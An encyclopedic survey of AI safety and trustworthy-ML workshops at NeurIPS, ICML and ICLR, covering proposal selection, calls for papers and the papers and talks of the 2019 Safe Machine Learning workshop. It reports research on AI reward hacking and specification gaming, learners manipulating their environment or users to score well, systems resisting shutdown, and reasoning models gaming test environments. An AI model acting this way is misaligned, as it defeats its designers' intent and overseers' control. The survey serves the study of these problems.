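# Safety workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR since 2019

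## What a conference workshop is and how it gets accepted

In machine learning, programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Since 2019, researchers have run one-day workshops on making such systems safe, trustworthy and socially responsible, and in later years on "AI safety" by name. The workshops take place at the three largest machine learning conferences: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Most invite papers from anyone through a public call. Supporters claim that these open calls brought academics into safety research who would otherwise have worked on something else. Whether that is true depends partly on who picks a workshop's subject and what an author gains or gives up by submitting a paper.

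### The three conferences

NeurIPS began in 1987. It accepted fewer than 100 papers that year and about 4,500 in 2024, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026). ICML held its 43rd meeting in Seoul in July 2026 and takes work from all areas of machine learning, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026), a German research institute. ICLR is the youngest of the three. Its founders explained in ICLR's *Call for Papers (Workshop Track)* for 2016 that they started it because representation learning had no venue. Representation learning is the study of how a system should encode images, speech or text so that it can learn from them. ICLR's scope is now much broader, and its 2027 submissions look set to pass 60,000, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026).

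In many sciences, journal articles count most, but machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. *Submit to journals*, a blog post, reports the common view that a good conference paper is worth as much as a journal article. The post suggests speed as the reason, since researchers may expect journals to be slower. Yoshua Bengio criticizes this system in *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*. He describes students who come to him two months before a deadline asking for an idea they could finish in time. He also points out that the three conferences overlap so much that authors send a rejected paper to the next one and get new reviewers.

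Most of the main programme consists of papers that have passed full peer review. For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS (2026) allowed nine pages of main text and required double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. Authors could respond to the reviews in writing before the decision. Workshops follow the main programme. ICML 2026 held its main conference from 7 to 9 July and its workshops on the next two days (ICML, 2026). NeurIPS 2026, held in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, will run its workshops from 11 to 13 December.

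A workshop is a one-day meeting on a single subject. Volunteer organisers choose the subject, invite the speakers and select the papers, and the conference includes the workshop in its official programme.

### From proposal to acceptance

Organisers start by sending a proposal to the conference's workshop chairs, researchers who serve for a year and decide which workshops take place. For NeurIPS 2026, *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) allowed three pages for the workshop and two for its organisers. The three pages had to cover the subject, the invited speakers (marking those who had already agreed), the diversity of speakers and organisers, and an estimate of attendance, though the chairs do not list audience size among their selection criteria. Teams that had run the same workshop before also had to report how many papers they had received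 and accepted, and how many people came.

The first NeurIPS criterion is that the subject be important, fresh and relevant to attendees. Applicants must also explain why the workshop should happen now and how it differs from the hundreds of earlier ones. ICML has similar criteria, and it tells applicants that "AI Safety" may interest many people but will probably not make a proposal stand out. It advises them to consider whether a dozen other teams are likely to propose almost the same theme. Its example of a better topic is how models represent uncertainty when they meet data unlike their training data. A safety proposal is therefore more likely to stand out if it focuses on one problem within safety and names that problem in the title.

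Both conferences prefer relevant speakers to famous ones. Zamzmi and colleagues write that common faults of past proposals include long lists of celebrities and lists of big names who have not agreed to come. The organising team needs some experience of running complex events, although the chairs also encourage junior researchers to join. The chairs look for diversity of gender, seniority, geography, employer and opinion about the subject, and they name teams from a single institution as a weakness. A company laboratory that wants to run a workshop therefore has a practical reason to look for partners at universities. The programme must also leave room for discussion, so a dozen invited talks in a row will count against a proposal.

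These criteria have changed little. Sedghi, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2022*, used most of the same ones but did not ask why the workshop should be held now. In 2022 the NeurIPS chairs planned to accept only one of several strong proposals on similar topics, while in 2026 they were willing to take one or two. ICLR kept the stricter rule for 2026 (Araujo, Dieng and colleagues, 2025, *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*). NeurIPS and ICLR neither favour nor penalise a workshop for being part of a series, but ICML favours the first or second edition of a theme, to give new groups a turn.

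How the chairs choose workshops also varies. At NeurIPS and ICLR, they appoint reviewers to assess each proposal in writing, with at least two per proposal at NeurIPS in 2026 (NeurIPS, 2026) and at least three at ICLR (ICLR, 2026). The chairs read these assessments, then settle the list by discussion rather than by adding up scores, taking into account the balance of subjects across the programme. ICML used no outside reviewers in 2026. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette (2026) write that they divided the proposals between them and first dropped any with a clear shortcoming, such as unconfirmed speakers or organisers without defined roles. They grouped the remaining 70 or so by topic, compared them side by side and cut the list to 44 over several video calls. They admit that some of the choices came down to their own taste as scientists.

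Neu and Paquette were confident that all 70 would have made great workshops. The number of rooms limited how many could be accepted, as it did at ICLR, and at NeurIPS the odds of acceptance differed between cities depending on the space available. A rejection is therefore fairly weak evidence about a proposal's quality, and the list of accepted workshops reflects the chairs' wish for variety as well as researchers' interest in a subject.

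### The call for papers and its terms

Once the chairs have accepted a workshop, its organisers publish a call for papers, which tells authors what subjects they want and the terms for submitting. NeurIPS leaves each workshop to advertise its own call. For 2026 the chairs announced the accepted workshops on 11 July, suggested 29 August as the deadline for papers and required every workshop to tell authors its decision by 29 September. This gave organisers seven weeks to attract papers and one month to review them. Some workshops give authors less time. The organisers of an ICML 2026 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations by which a neural network produces its output, published their call on 8 April for a deadline of 8 May (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026).

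Workshop papers tend to be shorter than conference papers, and organisers often welcome unfinished work. ICLR encourages every workshop to open a track for "tiny" papers, which might test one simple idea or offer a new analysis of someone else's published result. Araujo and colleagues want this track to reach authors who don't usually take part in conferences.

Workshop papers get a lighter form of peer review than main conference papers. NeurIPS asks organisers to recruit enough reviewers for each paper to get three reviews and for nobody to review more than three papers. Organisers may not assess work from their own institution. Since the 2026 rules, organisers and their doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers may not submit to the workshop either. Sedghi and colleagues had no such ban in 2022. Papers at earlier workshops could therefore come from the organisers' own groups, which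 matters when estimating how many newcomers a call attracted.

Workshops at NeurIPS are non-archival, so acceptance does not count as formal publication and authors may still publish the paper at a conference or in a journal. They therefore lose little by submitting. A researcher can show early results in December, collect comments and send an improved version to ICML a few weeks later. The main conferences allow this, and NeurIPS tells its reviewers that a paper may have already appeared at a non-archival workshop.

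Workshops also set rules on dual submission, which means sending one paper to two venues at the same time. A 2022 NeurIPS workshop on trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning (TSRML) allowed "dual submission with other workshops or conferences" (*Call for Papers*, 2022). An author could submit a paper that was still under review at another conference, or send it to a second workshop as well, provided the other venue agreed. Overlap with the author's recently published papers was also acceptable, but the workshop excluded papers already presented at the NeurIPS main conference or other machine learning conferences. This was in keeping with NeurIPS's general rule that workshops are not for finished, published work.

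Another workshop at the same conference, on trustworthy robots and other systems that act in the physical world, was much stricter. Its *Call for Papers* (2022) excluded work under review elsewhere, with two exceptions. Authors could submit a paper that was under review at the NeurIPS main conference, but they had to attach the reviews and a letter describing their improvements, and withdraw the paper from the workshop if the main conference accepted it. They could also submit a paper to a second NeurIPS workshop if that workshop published no proceedings and met on a different day.

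Permissive terms help attendance but make paper counts less informative. Under a rule like TSRML's, a workshop can accept papers that researchers wrote for another venue and would have written anyway. The number of papers at a safety workshop is therefore an upper limit on the research its call prompted, and probably well above the actual amount.

### The day, and who pays for it

A NeurIPS workshop lasts seven to nine hours. Invited speakers give the longer talks, and the organisers pick some of the submitted papers for short contributed talks and the rest for posters. Most programmes include a panel discussion. Organisers may introduce the day or moderate a panel, but NeurIPS and ICLR do not let them give talks at their own workshop. The Safe Machine Learning workshop at ICLR in 2019 followed this pattern on a small scale. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019), written by one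 of the organisers, describes an invited talk and a contributed talk on each of three areas, followed by panels, before an audience of about 100.

NeurIPS provides each workshop with a room, a standard set of microphones, a panel table, poster boards, live streaming and five free registrations (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026, *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops*). ICML also gives five registrations, and ICLR will give four in 2027. NeurIPS and ICML do not pay for speakers' travel, but both mention that some workshops have found outside funders for it. Organisers also pay for coffee and extra microphones. ICML (2025) will not handle sponsors' money for workshops, so organisers have to make their own arrangements with each sponsor.

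Organizers therefore have to think about sponsorship from the start. When ICLR (2018) invited its first workshop proposals, it asked for a funding plan that named any committed sponsors. Organizers whose subject already has a willing funder can pay to bring speakers from other continents. Otherwise, they depend on speakers whose employers will cover their travel.

### ICLR's change of format in 2019

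Before 2019 nobody could organise a safety workshop within ICLR's official programme, because ICLR had only a single workshop track, a second and easier way to present a paper on any subject the conference covered. For the 2018 meeting ICLR asked for abstracts of at most three pages on late-breaking results, very new ideas or positions. Review was light and single-blind, so reviewers could see who the authors were. ICLR also invited some papers that the main conference had rejected to the track, without further review. Authors could publish their abstracts elsewhere, so the terms resembled those of a workshop today. But the track had no subject of its own and no organisers who could set one, so a paper on safety would have appeared among posters on speech recognition and optimisation, with no session for readers interested in safety.

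ICLR replaced the track with workshops by topic in May 2019. In its call for proposals, ICLR was especially interested in new subjects, such as interpretable machine learning, fairness, transparency and governance. Safety was not among the examples, but ICLR accepted the Safe Machine Learning workshop that first year.

### Four terms from the calls

Near-term safety is work on failures of present systems. For example, a program that screens job applicants may repeat prejudice it learned from past hiring decisions. Long-term safety is work on risks that researchers expect from more capable systems. For example, a system may learn to keep its operators from switching it off, because it can get no more reward (the score it is trained to increase) once it is off.

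Value alignment means making a system pursue what people want. Krakovna reports that a panel at the 2019 workshop recommended testing alignment in complex environments, for example by having a system build new structures in the video game Minecraft without touching the existing ones. Most people would take that condition for granted, but a simple instruction to build doesn't include it.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In the standard case, an image classifier mislabels a photograph after changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers usually treat adversarial examples as a near-term safety problem, but the boundary isn't strict. The panellists in 2019 observed that when a system finds a way to score well without doing its task, it has in effect found an adversarial example for its own reward.

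## Safe machine learning: the ICLR 2019 workshop and its forerunners

ICLR had no workshops on specific topics before 2019, but ICML and NIPS (as NeurIPS was abbreviated until 2018) hosted at least four on closely related questions in 2016 and 2017. Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford University, helped organise all of them. Their focus moved from reliability to value alignment within two years.

### Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild

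The first workshop took place at ICML in New York in June 2016. In the call, *CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016), the organisers asked how anyone can be confident that a system will keep working on new inputs or on inputs chosen to make it fail. They gave autonomous driving as an example and wanted methods with guarantees. Four of the six organisers worked at universities, and the other two, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on long-term safety.

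Steinhardt also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which came out that month. The paper lists five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended, harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Two of them, side effects and reward hacking, arise when designers give a system the wrong objective. Side effects are damage the system does to things its objective leaves out. Reward hacking is collecting a high reward in a way the designers never meant. Both were topics in the 2019 call.

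The workshop moved to NIPS in Barcelona that December. Steinhardt, Percy Liang of Stanford and Adrian Weller of Cambridge stayed on as organisers, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley and David Duvenaud of Toronto joined them. The conference's page, NIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, gives four aspects of reliability:

- Robustness is the ability to cope with adversaries, corrupted data, wrong modelling assumptions and changed conditions.
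- Awareness means that a system notices when conditions have changed, or when its confidence no longer matches its accuracy.
- Adaptation is adjustment to new situations or objectives.
- Monitoring lets people keep track of what the system is doing.

The organisers' September call, also headed *CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016), listed a fifth aspect, value learning, which covered how a system could learn what its users care about and how it should act while unsure. The conference's description omits value learning, but the programme still included it, with a talk by Anca Dragan on learning reliable objectives. Most of the other talks dealt with existing systems. The workshop book, NIPS (2016), lists talks by D. Sculley on a checklist for testing machine learning products and Mykel Kochenderfer on collision avoidance for aircraft.

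Long-term safety appeared mainly in this workshop's submitted papers. Krakovna (2016) picked out three of them in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*. One examined what can go wrong when designers reward a system for complying with a person who wants to switch it off. Another proposed "intrinsic fear", in which a system learns to estimate how likely a situation is to end in catastrophe within a certain number of steps. The third studied a system that is still learning what its reward is and might influence that process in its own favour.

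The workshop's funders also came from the part of the field concerned with long-term risks. Steinhardt thanked the Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre on threats to humanity's survival. CSER said it supported the workshop because such events embed safety in the wider field and encourage leading researchers to publish on it. It counted 29 papers "in AI safety", which is generous, since the contributed talks included one on a debugger for Google's TensorFlow software. Some researchers probably took part without thinking of their work as safety research.

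For the next edition, at ICML in August 2017, the organisers added value alignment and reward hacking to the topics in their call (ICML). They also added human factors, such as how users' mistakes affect a system's guarantees.

### Aligned Artificial Intelligence

*Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, a workshop devoted to alignment, was organised by Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues at NIPS on 9 December 2017. The organisers argued that an employee or contractor whose incentives differ from the employer's will often do the wrong thing, and they expected the same of artificial agents. They noted that systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a reward, already "hacked" their reward functions fairly often.

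They wanted papers on three challenges. The first was learning complex rewards that reflect what people want, for example from demonstrations or feedback. The second was reliability, which had been the subject of the earlier workshops. The third was dealing with the limited reasoning and incomplete information of both the system and its users, who may describe a task badly. The other members of the team were Duvenaud, Dragan and David Krueger.

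The speakers in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' programme included Paul Christiano on learning from human feedback, Jan Leike on learning reward functions and Gillian Hadfield on what alignment researchers could learn from the theory of incomplete contracts. Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher on adversarial examples, spoke about how they relate to alignment. Abel, who attended the conference, had the impression that safety research was starting to mix with the wider field, and welcomed it.

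### The 2019 call and its three categories

Weller was also one of the eight organisers of the ICLR workshop, which met in New Orleans on 6 May 2019. Silvia Chiappa, Victoria Krakovna, Jonathan Uesato and Ray Jiang worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. The other three were Adrià Garriga-Alonso of Cambridge, Andrew Trask of Oxford and Christina Heinze-Deml of ETH Zürich, according to *SafeML2019*, a page on EasyChair, the website used to submit papers. Steinhardt listed the funders in the 2016 call, but Krakovna thanks the 2019 sponsors without naming them.

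The organisers reused some earlier wording. Their question about how a system can detect and adapt to changes in its environment nearly matches one in Steinhardt's call of September 2016, including the examples in brackets. The new framework came from a 2018 article by Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind, which sorts safety problems into three categories. ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* defines specification as "defining the purpose of the system", robustness as designing the system to withstand perturbations, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling the system's activity before and during its operation.

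The call listed eleven subjects under these headings, each with one or more questions.

| Category | Subject | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Reward hacking | How can designers build systems that do not exploit a gap between the reward and what they meant? |
| Specification | Side effects | How can an agent pursue its goal without needless disruption to its surroundings? |
| Specification | Fairness | How can developers keep prejudice and inequality in the data out of the system? |
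| Robustness | Adaptation | How can a system detect changes in its environment and adjust to them? |
| Robustness | Verification | How can researchers verify meaningful properties of large systems? |
| Robustness | Worst-case robustness | How can they prevent catastrophic failure, or put a limit on its probability? |
| Robustness | Safe exploration | How can an agent learn by trial and error without a catastrophe during training? |
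| Assurance | Interpretability | How can people tell that a system works as intended before they deploy it widely? |
| Assurance | Monitoring | How can people tell whether a large system is performing well in use? |
| Assurance | Privacy | How can developers stop a system from revealing personal information in its training data? |
| Assurance | Interruptibility | How can a system stay safe if being switched off would cost it reward? |

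In this scheme, fairness and reward hacking are the same type of problem. A hiring program that repeats past prejudice may be copying earlier decisions accurately. The fault lies in what its developers asked for, as it does when an agent collects reward without doing its task. The scheme also groups privacy with interruptibility, and adversarial examples, which fall under worst-case robustness, with safe exploration. Researchers on fairness or privacy could therefore submit to a safety workshop without taking any view on more advanced systems. One of the organisers' stated aims was to bring near-term and long-term safety researchers together and explore what their approaches had in common.

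Some subjects fit their category imperfectly. Privacy has little to do with monitoring or controlling a system, and interpretability is useful well beyond assurance. Even so, CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, later used the same three categories to explain AI safety to policymakers.

The organisers first requested extended abstracts of up to four pages with the authors' names on them, according to the workshop's EasyChair page. They later allowed up to eight pages, switched to double-blind review and moved the deadline from 22 February to 1 March. Throughout, they accepted submissions that were under review elsewhere, and they published no formal proceedings.

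More than 40 people from both communities reviewed the papers. Christiano and Geoffrey Irving of OpenAI worked on value alignment, as did Leike and Tom Everitt of DeepMind. Solon Barocas of Cornell was known for work on fairness, and Nicholas Carlini of Google Brain for attacks on neural networks.

### Talks and panels

In the invited talk on specification, Hadfield-Menell explained how to formalise the value alignment problem using inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Krueger then presented a paper on systems that make their own task easier.

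In the invited talk on robustness, Goodfellow urged researchers to consider other kinds of attack, and also defences that change over time. Most work on adversarial examples at the time dealt only with attackers who make tiny changes to an existing image. In the contributed talk on robustness, Avraham Ruderman presented a paper co-authored with the organiser Uesato. It describes a method for finding situations in which a trained agent performs worst, such as simple mazes where it fails to find the goal.

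Cynthia Rudin, speaking on assurance, disputed the common belief that an interpretable model must be less accurate. In the contributed talk on assurance, Beomsu Kim proposed an explanation for why training a network on adversarial examples makes its gradients easier to interpret. Gradients show how strongly each part of an input affects the output. Kim's paper connected robustness with assurance, two of the workshop's three categories.

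The first panel discussed what the areas had in common and, according to Krakovna, mainly concluded that progress in interpretability would help with every safety problem. The second panel, on priorities, recommended studying adversarial examples with realistic assumptions about the attacker, improving cybersecurity and involving social scientists more in defining fairness. It also called for complex environments in which to test value alignment, the only priority Krakovna reports that was specific to long-term safety.

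### What came in

The workshop accepted 35 papers. Krakovna classes five of them as long-term safety or value alignment and the other 30 as near-term safety. Of the near-term papers, 14 were on adversarial examples, five on interpretability, three on safe reinforcement learning, three on other kinds of robustness, two on fairness, two on verification and one on privacy. Krakovna attributes the imbalance to the submissions, since half of the near-term submissions were about adversarial examples.

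By the call's own categories, 22 of the near-term papers fall under robustness, six under assurance and only two under specification. Side effects and interruptibility do not appear in any of the 35 titles. The organisers could give every subject equal space in the call, but authors mostly submitted what they were already working on, which in 2019 was often adversarial examples.

The figure of five depends partly on where Krakovna drew the line between near-term and long-term work. Zac Kenton and colleagues tested how well agents avoid catastrophes in small grid-like worlds they have not seen before. They found that combining several models helps, as does training a separate classifier to block dangerous actions. Vanessa Kosoy proved a result about an agent that hands some decisions to an adviser to avoid mistakes it could never recover from. Krakovna counts both papers as long-term, although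 their subject is close to that of the three near-term papers on safe reinforcement learning. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments require AI developers to buy regulatory services from private companies overseen by the government. Their paper fits none of the eleven subjects.

### Two of the long-term papers

Krueger's paper is about a system that can score well either by doing its task or by changing the world to make the task easier. In Krakovna's example, a household robot has to predict whether its owner will want coffee. It could learn the owner's habits, or it could wake the owner very early, when the answer is almost certainly yes.

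The later version, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), includes a test that reduces the problem to a few lines of mathematics. In each round a learner predicts two random numbers and is scored on its squared error. Both numbers have an average of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero unless the learner exploits a loophole. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number, but it removes the next round's error on the first, which would otherwise average that number's variance, σ². Exploiting the loophole therefore lowers the learner's average error whenever σ² is greater than 0.25.

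An ordinary learning algorithm doesn't cheat, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the error in the current round, and a high prediction makes that error larger. Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and at regular intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happens to predict above 0.5 has less error in later rounds, so the method tends to copy it, and the cheating spreads even though the scoring rule hasn't changed. A developer who adopted population-based training to get better results could cause this behaviour without knowing that the incentive existed.

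Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, which can predict clicks better if it changes what its users like. Population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. To prevent this, the researchers moved each learner between copies of the environment so that it would not benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender. Krakovna had reported that the 2019 paper showed how to avoid the behaviour, but the later experiments weaken that result considerably.

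The other paper, Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019), tested a way to limit the harm from a reward that is only roughly right. A quantilizing agent compromises between imitating people and maximising reward. It might, for instance, consider the actions a human demonstrator could plausibly take, rank them by observed reward and choose at random from the top tenth. It should do better than the average demonstrator, but it will rarely pick the bizarre actions that score highest only because the reward is wrong. Carey altered three standard test environments, including a pinball video game, so that the observed reward differed from the true one. The quantilizing agent earned more true reward in all three than either pure imitation or ordinary reinforcement learning.

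Both papers differ in method from most of the near-term ones. Ruderman and colleagues took agents trained to navigate mazes and searched for mazes in which they failed. Krueger and Carey built the flaw into the environment and watched whether the learner exploited it. Such experiments can show that a learning method can fail in a certain way and that a remedy works in a simple case. They give little evidence of how often the failure happens in real products, and Krueger and colleagues stress that they designed their simulation so that users' interests shift.

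### Reward gaming as an adversarial example

The call put reward hacking under specification and adversarial examples under robustness. The panel observed that a system gaming its reward has found an adversarial example for that reward, which makes the two categories harder to separate.

Goodfellow (2017) had given the argument in detail at the NIPS workshop, in *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*. If developers train a model to predict how much people will like an outcome, and use its predictions as an agent's reward, the agent searches for whatever the model rates most highly. An attacker does the same when searching for an image that a classifier will confidently label an airplane but people see no airplane in. Goodfellow concluded that guaranteeing safety through alignment probably requires solving adversarial robustness first. Some alignment proposals rely on the agent being cautious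 when it is unsure, but Goodfellow pointed out that models are often more confident about adversarial examples than about normal inputs.

This is convincing when the reward is a learned model, because the model is wrong about what people want. It is less convincing for the coffee robot. Waking the owner early makes the robot's predictions more accurate, and the designers chose to reward accuracy. A more robust measure of accuracy would give the same high score, so the designers have to reward something else, which is a problem of specification. Reward gaming thus belongs to both categories, and a developer has to find out which fault is present before choosing a remedy.

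The panel also cautioned that near-term and long-term problems often resemble each other, but a solution to one may not work for the other, for example because it is not general enough to help with value alignment. Defences against adversarial examples illustrate this. Many protect a classifier against small changes to an image, but an agent pursuing reward can make changes of any size. Goodfellow had already said in 2017 that small changes were not the real problem, and that researchers working on alignment should study the inputs an agent would actually reach. Much of the work on adversarial examples was therefore probably less useful for value alignment than the panel's comparison suggests.

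Later research supports the comparison. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that even game-playing systems far stronger than any human are still vulnerable to adversarial attack. It concludes that many alignment proposals will fail if this weakness persists in more advanced systems.

Reward gaming has since become a near-term problem. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests of frontier language models in environments where they could score well by doing something undesirable. In four pairs of open-source models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of such behaviour by 32% to 170%, and common countermeasures did not eliminate it. Krakovna counted Carey's paper on this subject as long-term safety in 2019, but under the same definitions a similar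 paper today would count as near-term safety.

### Two other safety workshops in 2019

Two workshops at more general AI conferences served a different audience that year. One of them, SafeAI, was held in Honolulu on 27 January at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), it had 22 papers and covered safety engineering, ethical design, regulation and standards. Its call for papers, on EasyChair's *SafeAI 2019*, listed safety in system architectures first among its topics, and one keynote speaker came from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

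AISafety met in Macao on 11 and 12 August, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). EasyChair lists researchers from the French atomic energy commission and the defence company Thales among the organisers. Unlike the ICLR workshop, AISafety published formal proceedings. The first entry in dblp's listing, *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* (2019), is an invited paper on safety assurance for autonomous systems.

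## Trustworthy machine learning: workshops on robustness, security and privacy

Workshop organisers called a system "trustworthy" if it was robust, secure and fair, kept personal data private and could explain its decisions. They argued for these properties with examples such as self-driving cars, medical records and bail decisions, and rarely mentioned more advanced AI. The organisers of Safe Machine Learning at ICLR in 2019 addressed much of the same subject matter, but they also expected many of the problems to get worse as systems advanced.

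### What counted as trustworthy

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), which grew out of a course at the University of Tübingen, starts from four faults of machine learning models: they fail after small changes in the data, use sensitive features in ways that may treat some groups unfairly, make confident predictions on data unlike their training data, and cannot explain their decisions to users such as medical staff.

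ICML made trustworthy machine learning a topic in its main call for papers in 2020. According to *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), a comparison of AI ethics in China and the EU, ICML's examples were accountability, causality, fairness, privacy and robustness. NeurIPS listed AI safety that year under "social aspects of machine learning", next to fairness, privacy and interpretability. The main conferences therefore explicitly invited finished work on these subjects, and the workshops were probably most useful for early or unusual work.

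Trustworthy machine learning has no fixed list of topics. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) sorts the papers from six years of TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language processing, under fairness, robustness, privacy, explainability, truthfulness, and machine ethics and safety. Truthfulness is a natural addition for systems that write text, but it makes less sense for image classifiers, which the workshops described here usually studied.

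### Three workshops in 2019

The workshop Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning took place at ICML in Long Beach on 14 June 2019. According to the call from ICML (2019), the organisers were Sharon Li of Facebook, Balaji Lakshminarayanan of DeepMind, Dan Hendrycks of Berkeley, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University and Justin Gilmer of Google Brain. They invited papers on out-of-distribution detection (recognising inputs unlike the training data), robustness to corrupted or adversarial inputs, security, probabilistic neural networks and different types of uncertainty.

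The workshop organizers also asked for work on calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Formally, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p. If a medical system is 99% confident but right only 70% of the time, its confidence doesn't help doctors decide when to check its work.

This workshop became a series, keeping its name and most of its organisers. In 2020 Jasper Snoek replaced Gilmer, and the new call dropped security and added out-of-distribution generalisation, which means continuing to perform well on unfamiliar data rather than just detecting it. Silvia Chiappa, who had helped organise Safe Machine Learning, and Sebastian Nowozin of Microsoft joined in 2021. That year the organisers wrote that models should be "safely deployed in open environments" (ICML (2021)), whereas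 the earlier calls had said they should "reliably predict". The list of subjects hardly changed, so the word "safely" doesn't indicate a new kind of research.

The workshop Safety and Robustness in Decision Making met at NeurIPS on 13 December 2019. Its organisers worked at Google, Facebook, the Technion, the University of New Hampshire and Caltech. They used "safety" to mean that a system interacts safely with its users and performs well despite noise, a changing environment or a wrong model of the world. They named applications including driving, power systems, health care and finance (NeurIPS (2019)).

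Several speakers discussed off-policy evaluation, which uses records of decisions made under an old rule to estimate how well a new rule would work. A hospital could use it to assess a treatment rule before trying it on patients. This is difficult with long records because they rarely match what the new rule would have done. If the two rules have a 90% chance of agreeing at each step, the chance that they agree for 50 steps in a row is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A speaker from Cornell called this the curse of horizon and presented an estimator that avoids it in some settings.

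A speaker from EPFL in Lausanne spoke about making decisions from limited data. One approach is to consider every probability distribution reasonably close to the data and choose the decision with the lowest worst-case expected loss. The speaker presented a proof that this is optimal for a certain way of measuring closeness. The talk most related to value alignment, given by a speaker from the University of Texas at Austin, was about safe imitation learning, in which a robot learns from a demonstrator without being told the demonstrator's reward function.

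The third workshop, Debugging Machine Learning Models, was part of ICLR's first set of topic-based workshops. Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard, Sarah Tan, Julius Adebayo, D. Sculley, Rich Caruana and Jacob Steinhardt organised it, and OpenAI and Google sponsored it. The organisers described the need to find and correct a model's systematic mistakes before deployment as a safety challenge (ICLR (2019)). Their examples were decisions about jobs, bail, parole and loans.

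The programme included software demonstrations as well as papers, and the prizes went to practical work such as tools for mapping a model's errors and verifying neural networks. Cynthia Rudin, who also spoke at Safe Machine Learning, questioned the workshop's premise in a talk titled "Don't debug your black box, replace it".

### Security researchers take up the word

The workshops with "trustworthy" in their titles came largely out of computer security. ICML's *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (2019) took place on the same day as the uncertainty workshop. The organisers wanted work on adversarial examples, data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data), model stealing and private learning, and they listed 33 posters. Contributors included Bo Li, Chaowei Xiao, Xinyun Chen, Dawn Song, Huan Zhang and Zico Kolter, all of whom later organised workshops of this kind.

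The workshop Towards Trustworthy ML followed at ICLR on 26 April 2020, online instead of in Addis Ababa. Nicolas Papernot of Google Brain and Florian Tramèr of Stanford chaired it, and Carmela Troncoso, Nicholas Carlini and Shibani Santurkar organized it with them. The organizers thought too much research dealt with problems that were mathematically convenient but far from real threats. ICLR's *Towards Trustworthy ML* (2020) lists five areas where they wanted progress.

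1. The first was robustness beyond Lp balls. The usual restriction to small changes can be written as ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, where x is the original input and x′ the altered one. In the commonest version for images, no pixel may change by more than ε. The organisers called this a "toy" problem and suggested studying malware detectors, ad blockers and voice assistants.
2. Defences could use more information than a single input. An online service could, for instance, remember earlier queries and notice someone sending thousands of nearly identical images. A model could also fail gracefully by answering "don't know".
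3. Researchers usually add privacy to existing methods, and the organisers wanted methods designed for it from the start.
4. Most research on fairness assumes that a model's owner will cooperate. The organisers suggested treating the owner as the adversary and improving fairness from outside, for example by changing the inputs.
5. Adversarial methods could protect people against systems with questionable purposes, such as ones that invade their privacy.

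The organisers also argued that these topics all concern stability. Privacy and adversarial robustness fit that description well. Differential privacy, the standard formal definition of privacy, requires a training method to produce almost the same results with or without any one person's data. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person, and any set S of possible results, the method M must satisfy P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S), where a smaller ε means more privacy. Adversarial robustness requires almost the same answer after a small change to the input. Fairness fits less well, since a hiring program that copies past prejudice can be stable. It belongs with the other topics because unfair systems harm people and lose their trust.

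Two of the four invited speakers, Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Timnit Gebru, discussed social questions. But of the 16 accepted papers, two were about fairness, one was about privacy, and nearly all the rest were about attacks and robustness. A paper on the politics of adversarial machine learning differed in style from the others, and its authors came from law, security and political research as well as Microsoft.

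### Joining security and safety

In May 2021 Xinyun Chen, Cihang Xie, Ali Shafahi, Bo Li, Ding Zhao, Tom Goldstein and Dawn Song ran an online workshop at ICLR to connect security and safety researchers. In *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, Chen, Xie and colleagues write that security researchers look for the worst an attacker can do, while safety researchers define constraints that a system must always satisfy, such as a car not hitting pedestrians.

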